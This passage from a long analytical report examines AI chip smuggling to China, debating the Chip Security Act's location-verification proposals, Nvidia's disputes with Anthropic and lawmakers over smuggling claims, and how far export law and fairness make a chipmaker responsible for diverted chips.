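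Nvidia has a good case against kill switches and a weak one against software that checks a chip's location. Its strongest remaining argument is that a small requirement may later grow into a larger one.

### "Potentially infeasible"

The industry also objects on practical grounds. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) takes the phrase from an MIT Technology Review article of 12 November.

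"Untested" is a reasonable description of locating a chip from its response times, since Nvidia has published no accuracy figures for its software. It is a poor description of audits, because Nvidia and Supermicro have both inspected customers' sites. "Potentially infeasible" is harder to defend, because the committee's text requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the Act becomes law. If location signals did not work, Commerce could require a different technique.

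The association also represents companies that may have nothing like Fleet Intelligence, and a requirement that is easy for Nvidia could be difficult for a smaller chip designer. The association's letter therefore does not show that Nvidia would be unable to comply.

Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had discussed technical safeguards with him privately and had told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". He added, "They never put anything in writing," according to Bot Mutiny. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account.

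This is one side's memory of a conversation, and Foster wants the bill to pass. He is also a former particle physicist who has designed chips, so he is less likely than most members of Congress to have misunderstood an engineer. "We can do this" could still have meant only that Nvidia could build a location check, not that it would stop a determined smuggler.

Nvidia's products make Foster's account believable, whatever its staff told him. The June text would allow chips to be located by sending signals to a "trusted landmark server" using secure software or firmware, which is close to what Nvidia reportedly planned for Fleet Intelligence. That makes it hard for Nvidia to argue that location checks are impossible on its newest chips, although it could argue that they are unreliable or too costly for some buyers.

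### Criticism that the bill is too weak

Some critics think the bill asks for too little. FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, said in its *Action Alert* (2026) before the committee vote that chipmakers would have to adopt "technical security measures". Senator Elizabeth Warren, who also supports the bill, said that any exported chip "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Under the committee's text, Commerce could choose periodic audits without tagging any chips.

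Rehman, a blogger who admits having no legal experience, makes two main criticisms. The first is that the inspections need only be "periodic", which could let buyers prepare for them. Rehman notes that nuclear inspectors also make random visits. The alleged replica servers in the New York case, which would have taken time to prepare, support this criticism. Commerce could fix this by requiring surprise visits in its rule, since nothing in the text Rehman quotes prevents them.

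The second criticism is that the bill could take effect too slowly. If it became law in December 2026, Commerce would have until December 2027 to require the first mechanisms. Commerce might not require stronger ones until December 2030, and could choose never to do so. The deadlines are only upper limits, so Rehman asks supporters to press for faster action. But a slower start would let Commerce test location checks on a few thousand chips before relying on them.

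Rehman also wants the register of chips and users to be compulsory. The register was already optional in May 2025, so the committee did not weaken this part.

The June text has a larger gap, because it does not direct Commerce to apply any requirement to chips inside the United States. A future smuggler could buy chips in a domestic sale, as Hsu did, and ship them abroad without installing any mechanism. This would be illegal, but smugglers are already breaking the law. Nvidia could close much of the gap by building the check into every chip's standard software, although many American customers would probably object.

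The Act would do little about chips already abroad. Commerce could require a mechanism when their owners next transfer them, but a smuggler would ignore the requirement. The Act would also do little about remote access, which a location check cannot detect.

Even so, location signals could catch some schemes that Nvidia's current checks would miss, such as the order that Liaw allegedly arranged for Megaspeed through a Japanese company. A requirement covering every exported chip would also apply to the Japanese company. If the servers never sent a signal from the location it had declared, someone would have to explain why.

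### Nvidia's position since Huang's testimony

Nvidia announced changes to its practice on 30 November, the week Huang was due before Congress, as Dille (2026) points out in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*. Three days later, Huang told senators that Nvidia was strengthening its safeguards, according to Mollman (2026) in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. In his written statement, he said that stopping smuggling "requires industry and government working in partnership" and promised to share information.

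None of this amounts to support for the Chip Security Act. At the hearing, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who champions the AI Overwatch Act, complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?" That bill concerns chip sales, and Faisal does not report Huang endorsing the tracking bill.

Nvidia has given up part of its original position, at least for neoclouds that must install Fleet Intelligence to buy its chips. In August 2025 it opposed controls built into hardware but favoured software features that the user controls. Nvidia can say that Fleet Intelligence is consistent with this because it is software that the customer installs, but a neocloud that must install it has much less control than one that can choose whether to.

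Nvidia still decides which buyers must run the software and what happens to those that refuse, and it can change those decisions. Under the Act, Commerce would make those choices for every exporter of advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's American rivals. That could suit Nvidia in one respect, because a customer who disliked tracking could not avoid it by buying from another American company. The Act would also cover buyers that are not neoclouds.

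## Disputes with Anthropic and other critics over smuggling claims

The sponsors of the Chip Security Act assume that chip smuggling is a real problem. In the spring of 2025, Nvidia was still mocking people who said it was. Its main target was Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models and uses Nvidia's chips.

### Anthropic's statement and Nvidia's reply

The two companies were arguing about the AI Diffusion Rule, published by the Biden administration in January 2025 and due to take effect on 15 May. It placed few restrictions on close allies, some limits on most other countries, and strict controls on adversaries such as China. The National (2025) reported that Nvidia and Microsoft had spent months urging the Trump administration to overhaul its chip export policy.

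Anthropic wanted the rule kept and tightened. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), dated 29 April, pointed out that buyers in the middle group could order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without review. Anthropic asked the Commerce Department to lower that limit and called for more money for BIS. It summarised the case the next day in a blog post, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025). Both documents mentioned smugglers "hiding processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packing GPUs alongside live lobsters".

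Nvidia replied that American firms should focus on innovation, and dismissed as "tall tales" the idea that anyone smuggles "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in such ways. *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Anthropic stood by its submission and said that national security is "bigger than the interest of any single company".

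Nvidia rejected a different claim from the one Anthropic had made. Anthropic wrote about processors and GPUs, which can be small, while Nvidia responded about large, heavy electronics. Nvidia also didn't mention Anthropic's more serious allegations, that Chinese firms were setting up shell companies in third countries and that several smuggling operations regularly did deals worth over $100 million. But Anthropic had made this easy by putting its most colourful examples in the summary.

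Nvidia got its way on the rule, which President Trump decided to cancel.

### The customs cases behind the examples

Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia claims, Chinese smugglers have used live lobsters* pointed out at the time that both incidents happened. Neither involved an AI data-centre chip.

The false pregnancy case dates from 25 November 2022, when a woman crossing from Macau to Zhuhai, in mainland China, told a customs officer she was five or six months pregnant but looked closer to giving birth. Bloomberg's *Woman With Fake Baby Bump Caught Smuggling Computer Chips Into China* (2022) reports that she was carrying 202 processors and nine smartphones. HotHardware's *Chinese Woman Busted Faking Pregnancy At Customs* identifies the processors as Intel Alder Lake. These are ordinary desktop chips, and Nvidia does not make them.

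On 28 April 2023, Hong Kong Customs (2023) stopped a supposedly empty car leaving over the Hong Kong-Zhuhai-Macao Bridge. Officers found about 280 kg of live lobsters and 70 computer display cards in the boot and arrested two men. They valued the whole load at about HK$600,000 (US$77,000). HotHardware's *Smuggler Tries Hiding NVIDIA GPUs With Live Lobsters* identified the cards from a customs photograph as Nvidia's Quadro K2200, a 2014 model for office workstations that sold for $45 or less and was far less powerful than an H100. At that price, all 70 would be worth about $3,000, which is hard to reconcile with the customs officers' description of them as "high-value".

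The smugglers were probably avoiding tax. Club386's *Core blimey! Smuggler straps 306 CPUs in girdle* notes that mainland China charges 13 percent value-added tax and Hong Kong charges none. Smuggling a desktop processor saves money on a product that is legal to buy in China, whereas buyers of H100s there have no legal way to import them. The two customs cases therefore show that people hide components on their bodies and in cars, but not that anyone was evading American export controls.

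They are also a poor guide to the scale of smuggling. It would take about 2,000 carloads like the one with the lobsters to match the $160 million of chips in Hsu's guilty plea.

Two other examples in Anthropic's submission are weaker than they look. One is a South Korean company that sent 53,000 "banned American chips" to China between 2020 and 2023. The chips were worth $12 million, or about $226 each, so few could have been leading AI chips. The other is Singapore's server fraud case, then valued at $390 million. Anthropic wrote that prosecutors alleged a scheme to transfer the servers to DeepSeek, but the reported charges concern lies to suppliers and do not mention DeepSeek.

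Nvidia's supporters could fairly call this careless, but not invented. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026) overstates Nvidia's denial when it reports that the company denied the two incidents ever happened. Read literally, the denial was only that large electronics are smuggled that way.

### What the weight of a Blackwell system rules out

When Huang denied on 17 May 2025 that there was evidence of diversion, he also cited the size of the hardware. Fortune quotes him as saying that a two-ton Grace Blackwell system, which holds up to 72 GPUs, would not fit in "your pocket or your backpack". He was right, but his point applies only to smuggling by a person on foot or in a small car.

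Nvidia's rebuttal does not address smuggling by freight with false paperwork, the usual method in the American cases, or the smuggling of smaller goods. Nvidia has sold the H100 as a single card that would fit in a suitcase, and even a full rack can be taken apart and shipped in pieces.

Small loads can be valuable too. In June 2024, Hong Kong Customs found 596 processors hidden in false compartments in one car. They were worth about HK$12 million (US$1.5 million), or about $2,600 each. Customs did not describe them as AI chips, but a car that can hide 596 processors could hide a fair number of H100 cards.

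According to TechSpot, a server with 72 Blackwell chips, built by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte, turned up in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. This is the kind of system Jensen Huang had in mind. If the report is right, someone got a machine of this size into China within about 18 months of his remark.

Huang had also said that such systems are "fairly easy to keep track of", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘There’s no evidence of any AI chip’*. A two-ton machine is easier to find in a warehouse than a card, but only if someone checks. Teter later testified that Nvidia does not know where all its controlled chips are, which suggests that often no one checked.

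### From smuggling to lawful sales

By the end of 2025, Anthropic was arguing mainly about chips that Nvidia wanted to sell to China legally. Tarun Chhabra, who leads Anthropic's national security policy, told a Senate subcommittee on 2 December that Chinese developers "freeload" on American ones through distillation, training a model to imitate a stronger one (Chhabra (2025)).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was blunter at the World Economic Forum in Davos the following month, just after the government opened the way for H200 sales. "I think this is crazy," he said in a Bloomberg interview. "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (*Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026).

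Amodei's criticism doesn't depend on whether Nvidia was telling the truth about smuggling, since he was objecting to a licensed trade. His comparison is overdone, because an H200, unlike a warhead, has many harmless uses. But it rests on a factual question about how soon China could make enough good chips of its own. Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amodei put the United States "many years ahead" in chipmaking. A later Anthropic policy paper, described by The Decoder, cited an analysis that Huawei would have 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Huang had told a House committee in 2025 that competitors like Huawei were "already stepping in" where Nvidia could not sell. If the analysis Anthropic cited is right, Huawei could replace only a small part of what Nvidia would otherwise supply.

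Huang tended to answer such warnings by questioning the people who gave them. Fortune reported in May 2026 that he said some chief executives have a "God complex" when they warn of an AI apocalypse. At a White House lunch on 29 September, he and other technology leaders reportedly questioned Amodei about his public warnings, and Amodei replied that it was important to be honest (Stan (2026), in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*). Their dislike goes back to at least 2022. Freedman (2026), in *Anthropic CEO called Jensen Huang 'kind of Trump-like' during heated dinner*, relays an account of a dinner that year at which Huang reportedly called an Anthropic executive a "bean counter" for comparing Nvidia's chips with Google's.

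The most elaborate attack on the critics' motives came from a Chinese commentator, not Nvidia. Sleepy (2026), in *英伟达听证会背后，Anthropic派系的五年围猎*, argues that a faction centred on Anthropic has been behind almost every move against Nvidia for five years, citing funding and career ties. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in Anthropic's first large funding round. The foundation he and his wife finance gave nearly $100 million to CSET, the Georgetown research centre, and several of CSET's staff, including Chhabra, joined the Biden White House in 2021.

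Even if all of that is correct, Moskovitz's money is not a reason to doubt CSET's estimate that a chip's response times can locate it to within 20 miles at best. The estimate depends on the speed of light, and anyone who doubts it can send signals to a few servers and measure the delays.

### Exchanges with lawmakers

At the hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Warren also questioned Huang's motives, saying that the only people willing to let the Chinese military use American AI were Huang and friends of his in the administration "who stand to make a lot of money from selling out" (Hendrix). According to Sleepy, she told reporters shortly before the hearing that if a technology company thinks it is too powerful to obey the law, perhaps the government should break it up.

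Warren asked Huang whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about chip smuggling, and he answered, "Not that I recall." According to CBS News, he also said that, to his knowledge, law enforcement had not asked him to preserve or hand over records. This may be true of Huang personally, but BIS had asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025.

Banks, her Republican partner on the AI Overwatch Act, attacked Nvidia for lobbying against the bill and then appearing to support it. Pete Ricketts, also a Republican, told Huang that he did not believe a word he said. Huang blamed bad actors in a complex supply chain, but lawmakers of both parties rejected that explanation, according to *Huang faces bipartisan criticism for claiming ignorance on China chip exports* (Touchberry, 2026). The explanation is partly right, since prosecutors describe such people deceiving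 server makers, but it does not explain why Nvidia had been so sure in 2025 that they did not exist.

Sleepy suggests that Anthropic's money is behind the senators' hostility. Amodei met Warren on 10 February 2026, and she and Banks later announced the Overwatch bill. Two days after the meeting, Anthropic made the first of two $20 million donations to Public First, a political organisation whose Republican branch has spent more than $260,000 supporting Ricketts's re-election.

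The timing is weaker evidence of influence than it seems. By Warren's own account, the bill reworked the GAIN AI Act, which Congress had dropped two months before the meeting because Nvidia and the White House opposed it. In December 2025, before any of these donations, Ricketts introduced his bill to freeze the chip limits for 30 months. The money may well help Anthropic's allies keep their seats, but nothing here suggests that it changed anyone's mind.

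### What each side stands to gain

Nvidia took a $5.5 billion write-down in 2025 after the US government began to require a licence for the H20, and its share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent since President Biden took office, according to Dyos (2025). Huang called the export controls "a failure". Smuggled chips bring in little money by Nvidia's standards, so its main interest in the dispute is preventing the stricter rules that may follow if people believe smuggling is common.

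Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and other Chinese developers and needs chips that Nvidia might otherwise sell to them, but it also takes a risk by criticising its supplier. eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) notes that Nvidia and Microsoft announced plans in November 2025 to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic. The investment would give Nvidia a stake in Anthropic's success, six months after Nvidia had accused it of manipulating regulators. When the board reinstated Huang a year later, Olson (2026) judged in *Nvidia's shocking U-turn is bad news for Anthropic* that his return would hurt Anthropic.

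Lawmakers gain too, because a scandal about smuggling makes it easier to pass a bill against smuggling.

Each side has a stake in the dispute, so its claims need checking. Anthropic's warning about smuggling is not evidence by itself if the company would have issued it whether or not smuggling was happening. The documents it cites are still worth as much as they would be from a disinterested source. Checking them has produced different results, although Anthropic's motive was the same throughout. The customs cases turned out to have nothing to do with AI chips, while the claim about smuggling worth over $100 million has held up well since Hsu's guilty plea.

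A speaker's interests are more useful for judging a statement that goes against them. Huang had strong reasons not to tell the Senate that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, so his admission is more persuasive than the same statement would be from Amodei.

### Claims that did not hold up

Nvidia has given up its claim that there is no evidence of diversion. Gregory Meeks, a Democratic congressman, said after Huang's House interview that Huang "now agrees that some Nvidia chips had been diverted". According to TechSpot, Moolenaar said Huang had dropped his argument that smuggling is "fake news" and had softened his stance on anti-smuggling legislation. Nvidia has not conceded that diversion is large, and as late as October 2026 it called the known amount "insignificant".

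That word is hard to reconcile with the estimate in Grunewald (2026), *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. But this estimate includes rented chips, which may have been legal, so Nvidia could be wrong about how much foreign chips matter to China but right that smugglers supplied only a small part of them.

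Anthropic has not publicly withdrawn any part of its 2025 submission. But it can no longer cite the chips hidden in a fake baby bump or packed with live lobsters as evidence of AI chip smuggling, or say that Singapore's prosecutors said the servers were for DeepSeek.

Anthropic's April 2025 prediction that export controls would force companies like DeepSeek onto "less efficient Chinese chips" has been wrong so far. DeepSeek released V4 a year later, and DePue's forensic study found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in both versions. Anthropic can reply that the government cancelled the rule the company was defending, so nobody knows whether that rule would have kept DeepSeek from getting those chips.

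## Whether a chipmaker is responsible for chips that others divert

When a chipmaker's products are diverted, legal liability, responsibility for preventing harm and blame are separate questions. If Nvidia ships chips to a buyer whose Chinese parent company is well hidden, it may owe a fine even if it checked carefully and did nothing blameworthy. A sales manager who hears that a buyer is smuggling and keeps quiet has behaved badly, even if the rumour turns out to be false and the sale was legal.

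### What the government would have to prove

BIS can fine a company on its own in a civil case, while a criminal case needs prosecutors and a court. Carlson and Huneke, in *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)*, describe civil enforcement as strict liability, which means the company's state of mind doesn't matter. But some violations require knowledge, and crimes require wilfulness.

| Type of case | What the government must prove | Example |
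|---|---|---|
| Civil, strict liability | The company exported a controlled chip without the licence it needed | A seller ships H100s to Malaysia for a firm whose parent is in China |
| Civil, with knowledge | The company dealt with a chip while aware of a high probability of a violation | A server maker repairs a machine that it is almost sure somebody smuggled |
| Criminal | Someone broke the rules wilfully, which roughly means knowing that it was unlawful | A broker forges papers to hide a Chinese buyer |

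A criminal conviction can bring up to 20 years in prison, according to Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*.

Strict liability does not extend far up the supply chain. When a Malaysian company sends a server to China, that company is the exporter, and to hold Nvidia liable, BIS would normally have to show that Nvidia had knowledge of the diversion when it sold the chip. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something has happened or will happen, so a seller can have it without proof that earlier chips were diverted.

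The current rule sets no numerical threshold for "high probability." The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revised “Knowledge” Definition, Revision of “Red Flags” Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed a stricter test, which would have replaced the phrase with "more likely than not" and taken into account what a reasonable person would have known. The bureau never adopted that wording. If a seller knew that six in ten buyers with a certain profile were fronts, it would have had knowledge under the 2004 proposal, but under the current rule its lawyers could argue that 60 percent is not a high probability.

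In Global-Tech v. SEB, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court held that a wilfully blind defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A careless seller that never suspected anything is not wilfully blind in this sense, although people often use the term for any failure to ask questions. Export law is somewhat stricter, because a seller that is aware that a fact is highly probable already has knowledge of it, whether or not it avoided confirming it, and avoidance is just one way to prove that awareness.

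### When ignored red flags count as knowledge

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* says a seller has no general duty to verify what a customer tells it unless there are red flags. If a red flag appears, the seller must inquire, and if the answers don't explain the problem, it should refuse the sale or submit the facts to BIS. A seller that goes ahead risks being found to have known about the problem. The guidance also warns companies not to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing where the goods will go.

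An employee's knowledge can count as the company's. The best recent example is Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, which agreed in July 2025 to pay $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. BIS had put the university on the Entity List in 2015, and Cadence went on selling to a customer called CSCC, which was the university under another name. Carlson (2025), in *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties*, lists what different employees knew:

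- Some employees in China at times wrote "CSCC" together with the university's Chinese name.
- Technical staff installed hardware on the university's premises.
- Finance staff noticed that CSCC had no internet presence and no credit history they could find.

BIS combined what several Cadence employees knew, though nobody alleged that the company's only export-control officer knew any of it. Cadence also had a letter from CSCC promising that no prohibited user was involved, but the letter did not protect it, because a promise from the suspected front is weak evidence. Courts that combine employees' knowledge in this way do not combine their intent, so the method works better for a fine than for a criminal conviction. Cadence also pleaded guilty to a crime, but it settled both cases, so no court tested the reasoning at a contested trial.

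Knowledge about Megaspeed was also scattered among Nvidia's staff. Reviewers knew about its ownership and lack of revenue, lawyers knew that US authorities had asked for records, Jensen Huang and his sales chief attended a meeting about Singapore's investigation, and inspectors later failed to get crates opened. For each sale, BIS could combine what they all knew at the time. BIS would have fewer sales to question if the block came early, but its date is disputed. The US agencies date it to June 2025, while Teter dates it to October.

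The case would still be weaker than the one against Cadence. Cadence's employees knew who the customer really was, while Nvidia's employees, as far as anyone has shown, knew only that others suspected Megaspeed, which was not on the Entity List. Nvidia also made inquiries, as the guidance recommends, and found nothing wrong at the several Megaspeed sites it inspected. BIS would have to show that a high probability of diversion remained after those inquiries, and then identify particular chips that Nvidia sold after that point and that went to China. The orders described in the December indictment would not be enough, because Megaspeed allegedly placed them with Supermicro through other companies.

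Megaspeed's ownership could make it easier to hold Nvidia liable. In October 2025 Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo said the company's compliance team had found that Megaspeed belonged to a company outside China and had "no China shareholders", according to a shareholder complaint described in Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Derivative Suit Names Jensen Huang, Others* (2026). If that was wrong and Megaspeed's ultimate parent was in China, Nvidia needed licences to export advanced chips directly to Megaspeed, and BIS could seek a fine without proving knowledge. Nobody has published evidence of such a parent after 2023.

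### Buyers who lie

A seller may rely on what its customer says, and repeat it on official forms, unless red flags oblige it to check. If a smuggler lies to the seller about the end user and the seller passes the lie on in good faith, the seller has done nothing wrong. The smuggler has committed the offence, because the export rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) forbid misleading officials "indirectly through any other person".

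A seller that was lied to will find it harder to claim good faith if the lie was easy to detect. The US attorney in Hsu's case, Nicholas Ganjei, called Hao Global "a shell company that had virtually no assets or resources", Dennis reports. The list of red flags includes a customer with "little or no business background", and a credit check on such a company should raise questions about a $55.6 million order. It is not public whether Lenovo ran a credit check or, if it did, what it found.

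A seller that discovers the lie later also has new duties, because it may not sell, move or service a chip once it knows that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it. Nvidia presents its refusal to repair smuggled servers as a reason not to buy them, but the law forbids it to repair a server that it knows was smuggled.

### Charges, subpoenas and lawsuits

By 8 December 2026 no prosecutor had charged Nvidia, and BIS had not announced a civil case against it. The Justice Department had subpoenaed Nvidia for information about the alleged diversion of Supermicro's products and about Megaspeed, according to AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026). Supermicro says that Megaspeed was never its customer, which would be true even if Megaspeed had ordered Supermicro's products through other companies. The attorney general, Todd Blanche,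 said that Nvidia was cooperating and was "not a target".

*Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (ABC News, 2026) cites sources who said Nvidia was a witness and not the subject of the investigation. In the department's usage, a target is someone whom substantial evidence links to a crime, and a subject is someone whose conduct the investigation covers. A witness is the safest of the three, but prosecutors can change that status as they read the documents. Blanche speaks only for the Justice Department, and the Commerce Department could still bring a civil case without having to prove wilfulness.

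The Supermicro case suggests that prosecutors do not always charge a company for what its insiders did. Liaw sat on Supermicro's board, and if he did what prosecutors allege, his knowledge could count as the company's. Yet Fortune (2026) reported in May that prosecutors had named neither Supermicro nor its other executives in the case, although the company had received a second subpoena from the Securities and Exchange Commission. Prosecutors could likewise decline to charge Nvidia even if reports that one of its employees was implicated in the affair prove correct.

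Mark Kistenmacher filed a proposed shareholder class action against Nvidia and Huang on 9 November 2026, alleging that they misled investors about Megaspeed and concealed Huang's relationship with one of its executives. The amended complaint covers people who bought Nvidia shares between 19 December 2024 and 12 November 2026, according to *Nvidia Securities Class Action (NVDA)* (Levine, 2026). Investors have until 8 January 2027 to ask to lead the case, and no judge has ruled on the claims.

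On 18 November, Steve Schnipper filed a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues directors and officers on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. He contrasts Rizzo's statement that Nvidia had found "no evidence of diversion" with the view of a Commerce Department official who found a Megaspeed data centre "suspicious" on a 2024 visit. Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Ex-CEO's Alleged Spy Affair* reports an investor's allegation that directors and executives made $2 billion from insider trades while ignoring warning signs about the affair.

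None of these plaintiffs has to prove that a chip reached China. Kistenmacher has to show that Nvidia intentionally or recklessly made a misleading statement about something important to investors, and that they lost money when the truth came out. The shares fell by more than 4 percent on 9 November and more than 5 percent the next day, but these falls followed news of the affair and of federal scrutiny, so even if he wins, the case might reveal little about diversion. The board's inquiry may reveal more. The board's independent members hired the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, and Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, is leading the inquiry, according to Dino (2026), in *Nvidia, CEO face shareholder class action over alleged investor deception*.

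### The argument that Nvidia should do more

The law sets a minimum, and Nvidia's critics want more than that. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nvidia could find out much more about its buyers at modest cost.
2. It profits from the sales.
3. It could foresee that some of its chips would reach China illegally and do harm there.
4. It should therefore do more to prevent this.

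The first premise is largely true. If an inspection cost $20,000, including flights and staff, inspecting 1,000 buyers twice a year would cost Nvidia $40 million, or about 0.03 percent of its revenue in the year to January 2025. Nvidia would lose more from slower sales and from honest customers who fail a strict check. But when prosecutors accused three people in March 2026 of trying to send servers to China through a company in Thailand, Nvidia said that the would-be smugglers had failed its checks despite several attempts, and that this showed its process "works well", according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. If the process works, Nvidia can use it on more buyers.

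Profit is a weaker reason to hold Nvidia responsible than critics suggest, because smuggled chips bring in little of its revenue, and distributors, freight companies and landlords profit too. But if someone has to pay for checks, it is fairer for the companies that profit from the trade to pay than for taxpayers.

Whether Nvidia could have foreseen the diversion depends on the date. Caro notes that Nvidia's 2015 annual review listed Alibaba and Baidu beside Google and Facebook as users of its chips, and at that time nobody had reason to treat them differently. After October 2022, a ban and strong demand made smuggling predictable, and by December 2024 the government had asked Nvidia how its chips had ended up in China. Nvidia would also find it hard to dispute that illegal sales do harm, because Huang told the Senate that export compliance is "essential to protecting national security". Before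 that, it could have relied on its longstanding argument that selling to China is good for America.

The premises therefore support a duty to take reasonable precautions, but not a duty to guarantee that no chip is diverted, since no precaution could achieve that.

### The reply, and what BIS can do

Nvidia's defenders reply that server makers and distributors are better placed to check buyers. These companies do deal directly with most small buyers, and they should make the first check. Nvidia can reasonably rely on them if it monitors how well they do it. Nvidia had some warning about Supermicro, which had broken export rules before, as Fortune pointed out after Liaw's arrest. Nvidia can also make supply conditional on good checks, a condition that a distributor cannot impose on Nvidia.

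The argument that Nvidia is less responsible because the government grants the licences used to be weak. Most of the alleged shipments went through countries such as Malaysia, where the declared sale needed no licence, so no official reviewed the buyer. The argument became stronger in November 2026, when BIS began to require licences for Malaysia and four other countries. If BIS approves a buyer on the basis of full and honest information, Nvidia is much less responsible when that buyer turns out to be a smuggler.

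The government also has investigators, who can seize records and question suspects, as Nvidia cannot. But it has few of them. In July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that its enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, gives these figures:

| BIS enforcement | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
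|---|---|---|
| Budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | 299 | 669 |
| Officials stationed overseas | 25 | 65 |

Nvidia took in $122 million about every eight hours in the year to January 2025. The 25 officials overseas also have to watch every other controlled product, including machine tools, aircraft parts and chipmaking equipment. Megaspeed alone imported about 136,000 chips, equivalent to about 17,000 eight-chip servers.

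The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requested $303 million for the whole Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which received $235 million, according to Mondaq. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 to 585 over 12 years. Most of the extra money came in 2022 and 2023, and BIS used it mainly to respond to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and to set up an office for technology supply chains, rather than for work on chips. BIS had no long-term plan for how many staff it needs.

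Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that new agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call, 2026). That is plausible, since BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, which is more than the enforcement budget it now wants. But if BIS judges its agents by the fines they bring in, it has a reason to pursue companies that can pay rather than shell companies like Hao Global, which usually can't.

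More staff at the Commerce Department would not help if their superiors held them back. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), former officials allege that this happened and that the department failed to act on evidence of smuggling. Companies are also getting less advice, as Powers (2026) finds in *Mind the Gap* that the department is stressing enforcement while engaging less with industry.

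These weaknesses are a reason not to leave the job to the government. Nvidia can't arrest anyone, but it can inspect far more sites than 25 officials can. Huang is right that no company can stop smuggling alone, but each company is still responsible for its share of the work, just as a shop has to lock its doors even though catching burglars is up to the police.

The reply's last claim is that strict duties would drive buyers to Chinese chips. The best test so far is Nvidia's whitelist, which reportedly cut its authorised customers in Asia by more than half in 2026. Tom's Hardware still found that demand for Nvidia's chips was intensifying. Losing some honest buyers is a real cost, but Nvidia can sell to others as long as it has more orders than chips. That could change if Chinese chips improve, or if the United States imposes the duty on Nvidia but not on its American rivals.

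A legal duty of this sort has a partial precedent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required factories that make chips for other companies to carry out checks. If BIS has not approved or authorised the designer, the factory must presume that an advanced chip is controlled until it can show otherwise, and the November 2026 rule left it fewer ways to do so, as Morrison Foerster explain. BIS could write a similar presumption for sales, treating a new cloud company as a diversion risk until the seller has verified its owners and its data centre.

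### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should often put the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Under this principle, whether a chipmaker is responsible for diverted chips depends on whether it could have prevented the diversion more cheaply than anyone else, which varies from case to case.

The first case is a new cloud company with little revenue and unclear owners that wants 100 servers. The seller dealing with it can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, by asking for bank statements, ownership records and a data-centre contract before accepting the order. If these checks take two analysts a week and cost $10,000, that is a tiny fraction of the order's value of about $28 million. Such a buyer also raises a red flag, so the seller has a legal duty to ask. Where Nvidia deals with the company itself,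 as it did with Megaspeed, the critics are right and Nvidia cannot shift responsibility to a server maker. A seller that gets good answers may sell, and has done nothing wrong if the documents later prove to be expert forgeries.

The second buyer is an established company that lies to a server maker about who will use the machines. The server maker is best placed to catch this, because it knows the buyer and can visit the site and switch on the servers. Nvidia, which sold the chips to the server maker, may never have heard of the buyer and is probably not liable. The defenders' reply is strong here, except where someone inside the server maker is helping the smuggler, as prosecutors allege Liaw did. Then the usual checks fail, and Nvidia becomes best placed to catch the diversion, because it can compare the server maker's orders with its own data on where the chips are running. This is a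 good reason for Nvidia to spot-check even partners it trusts.

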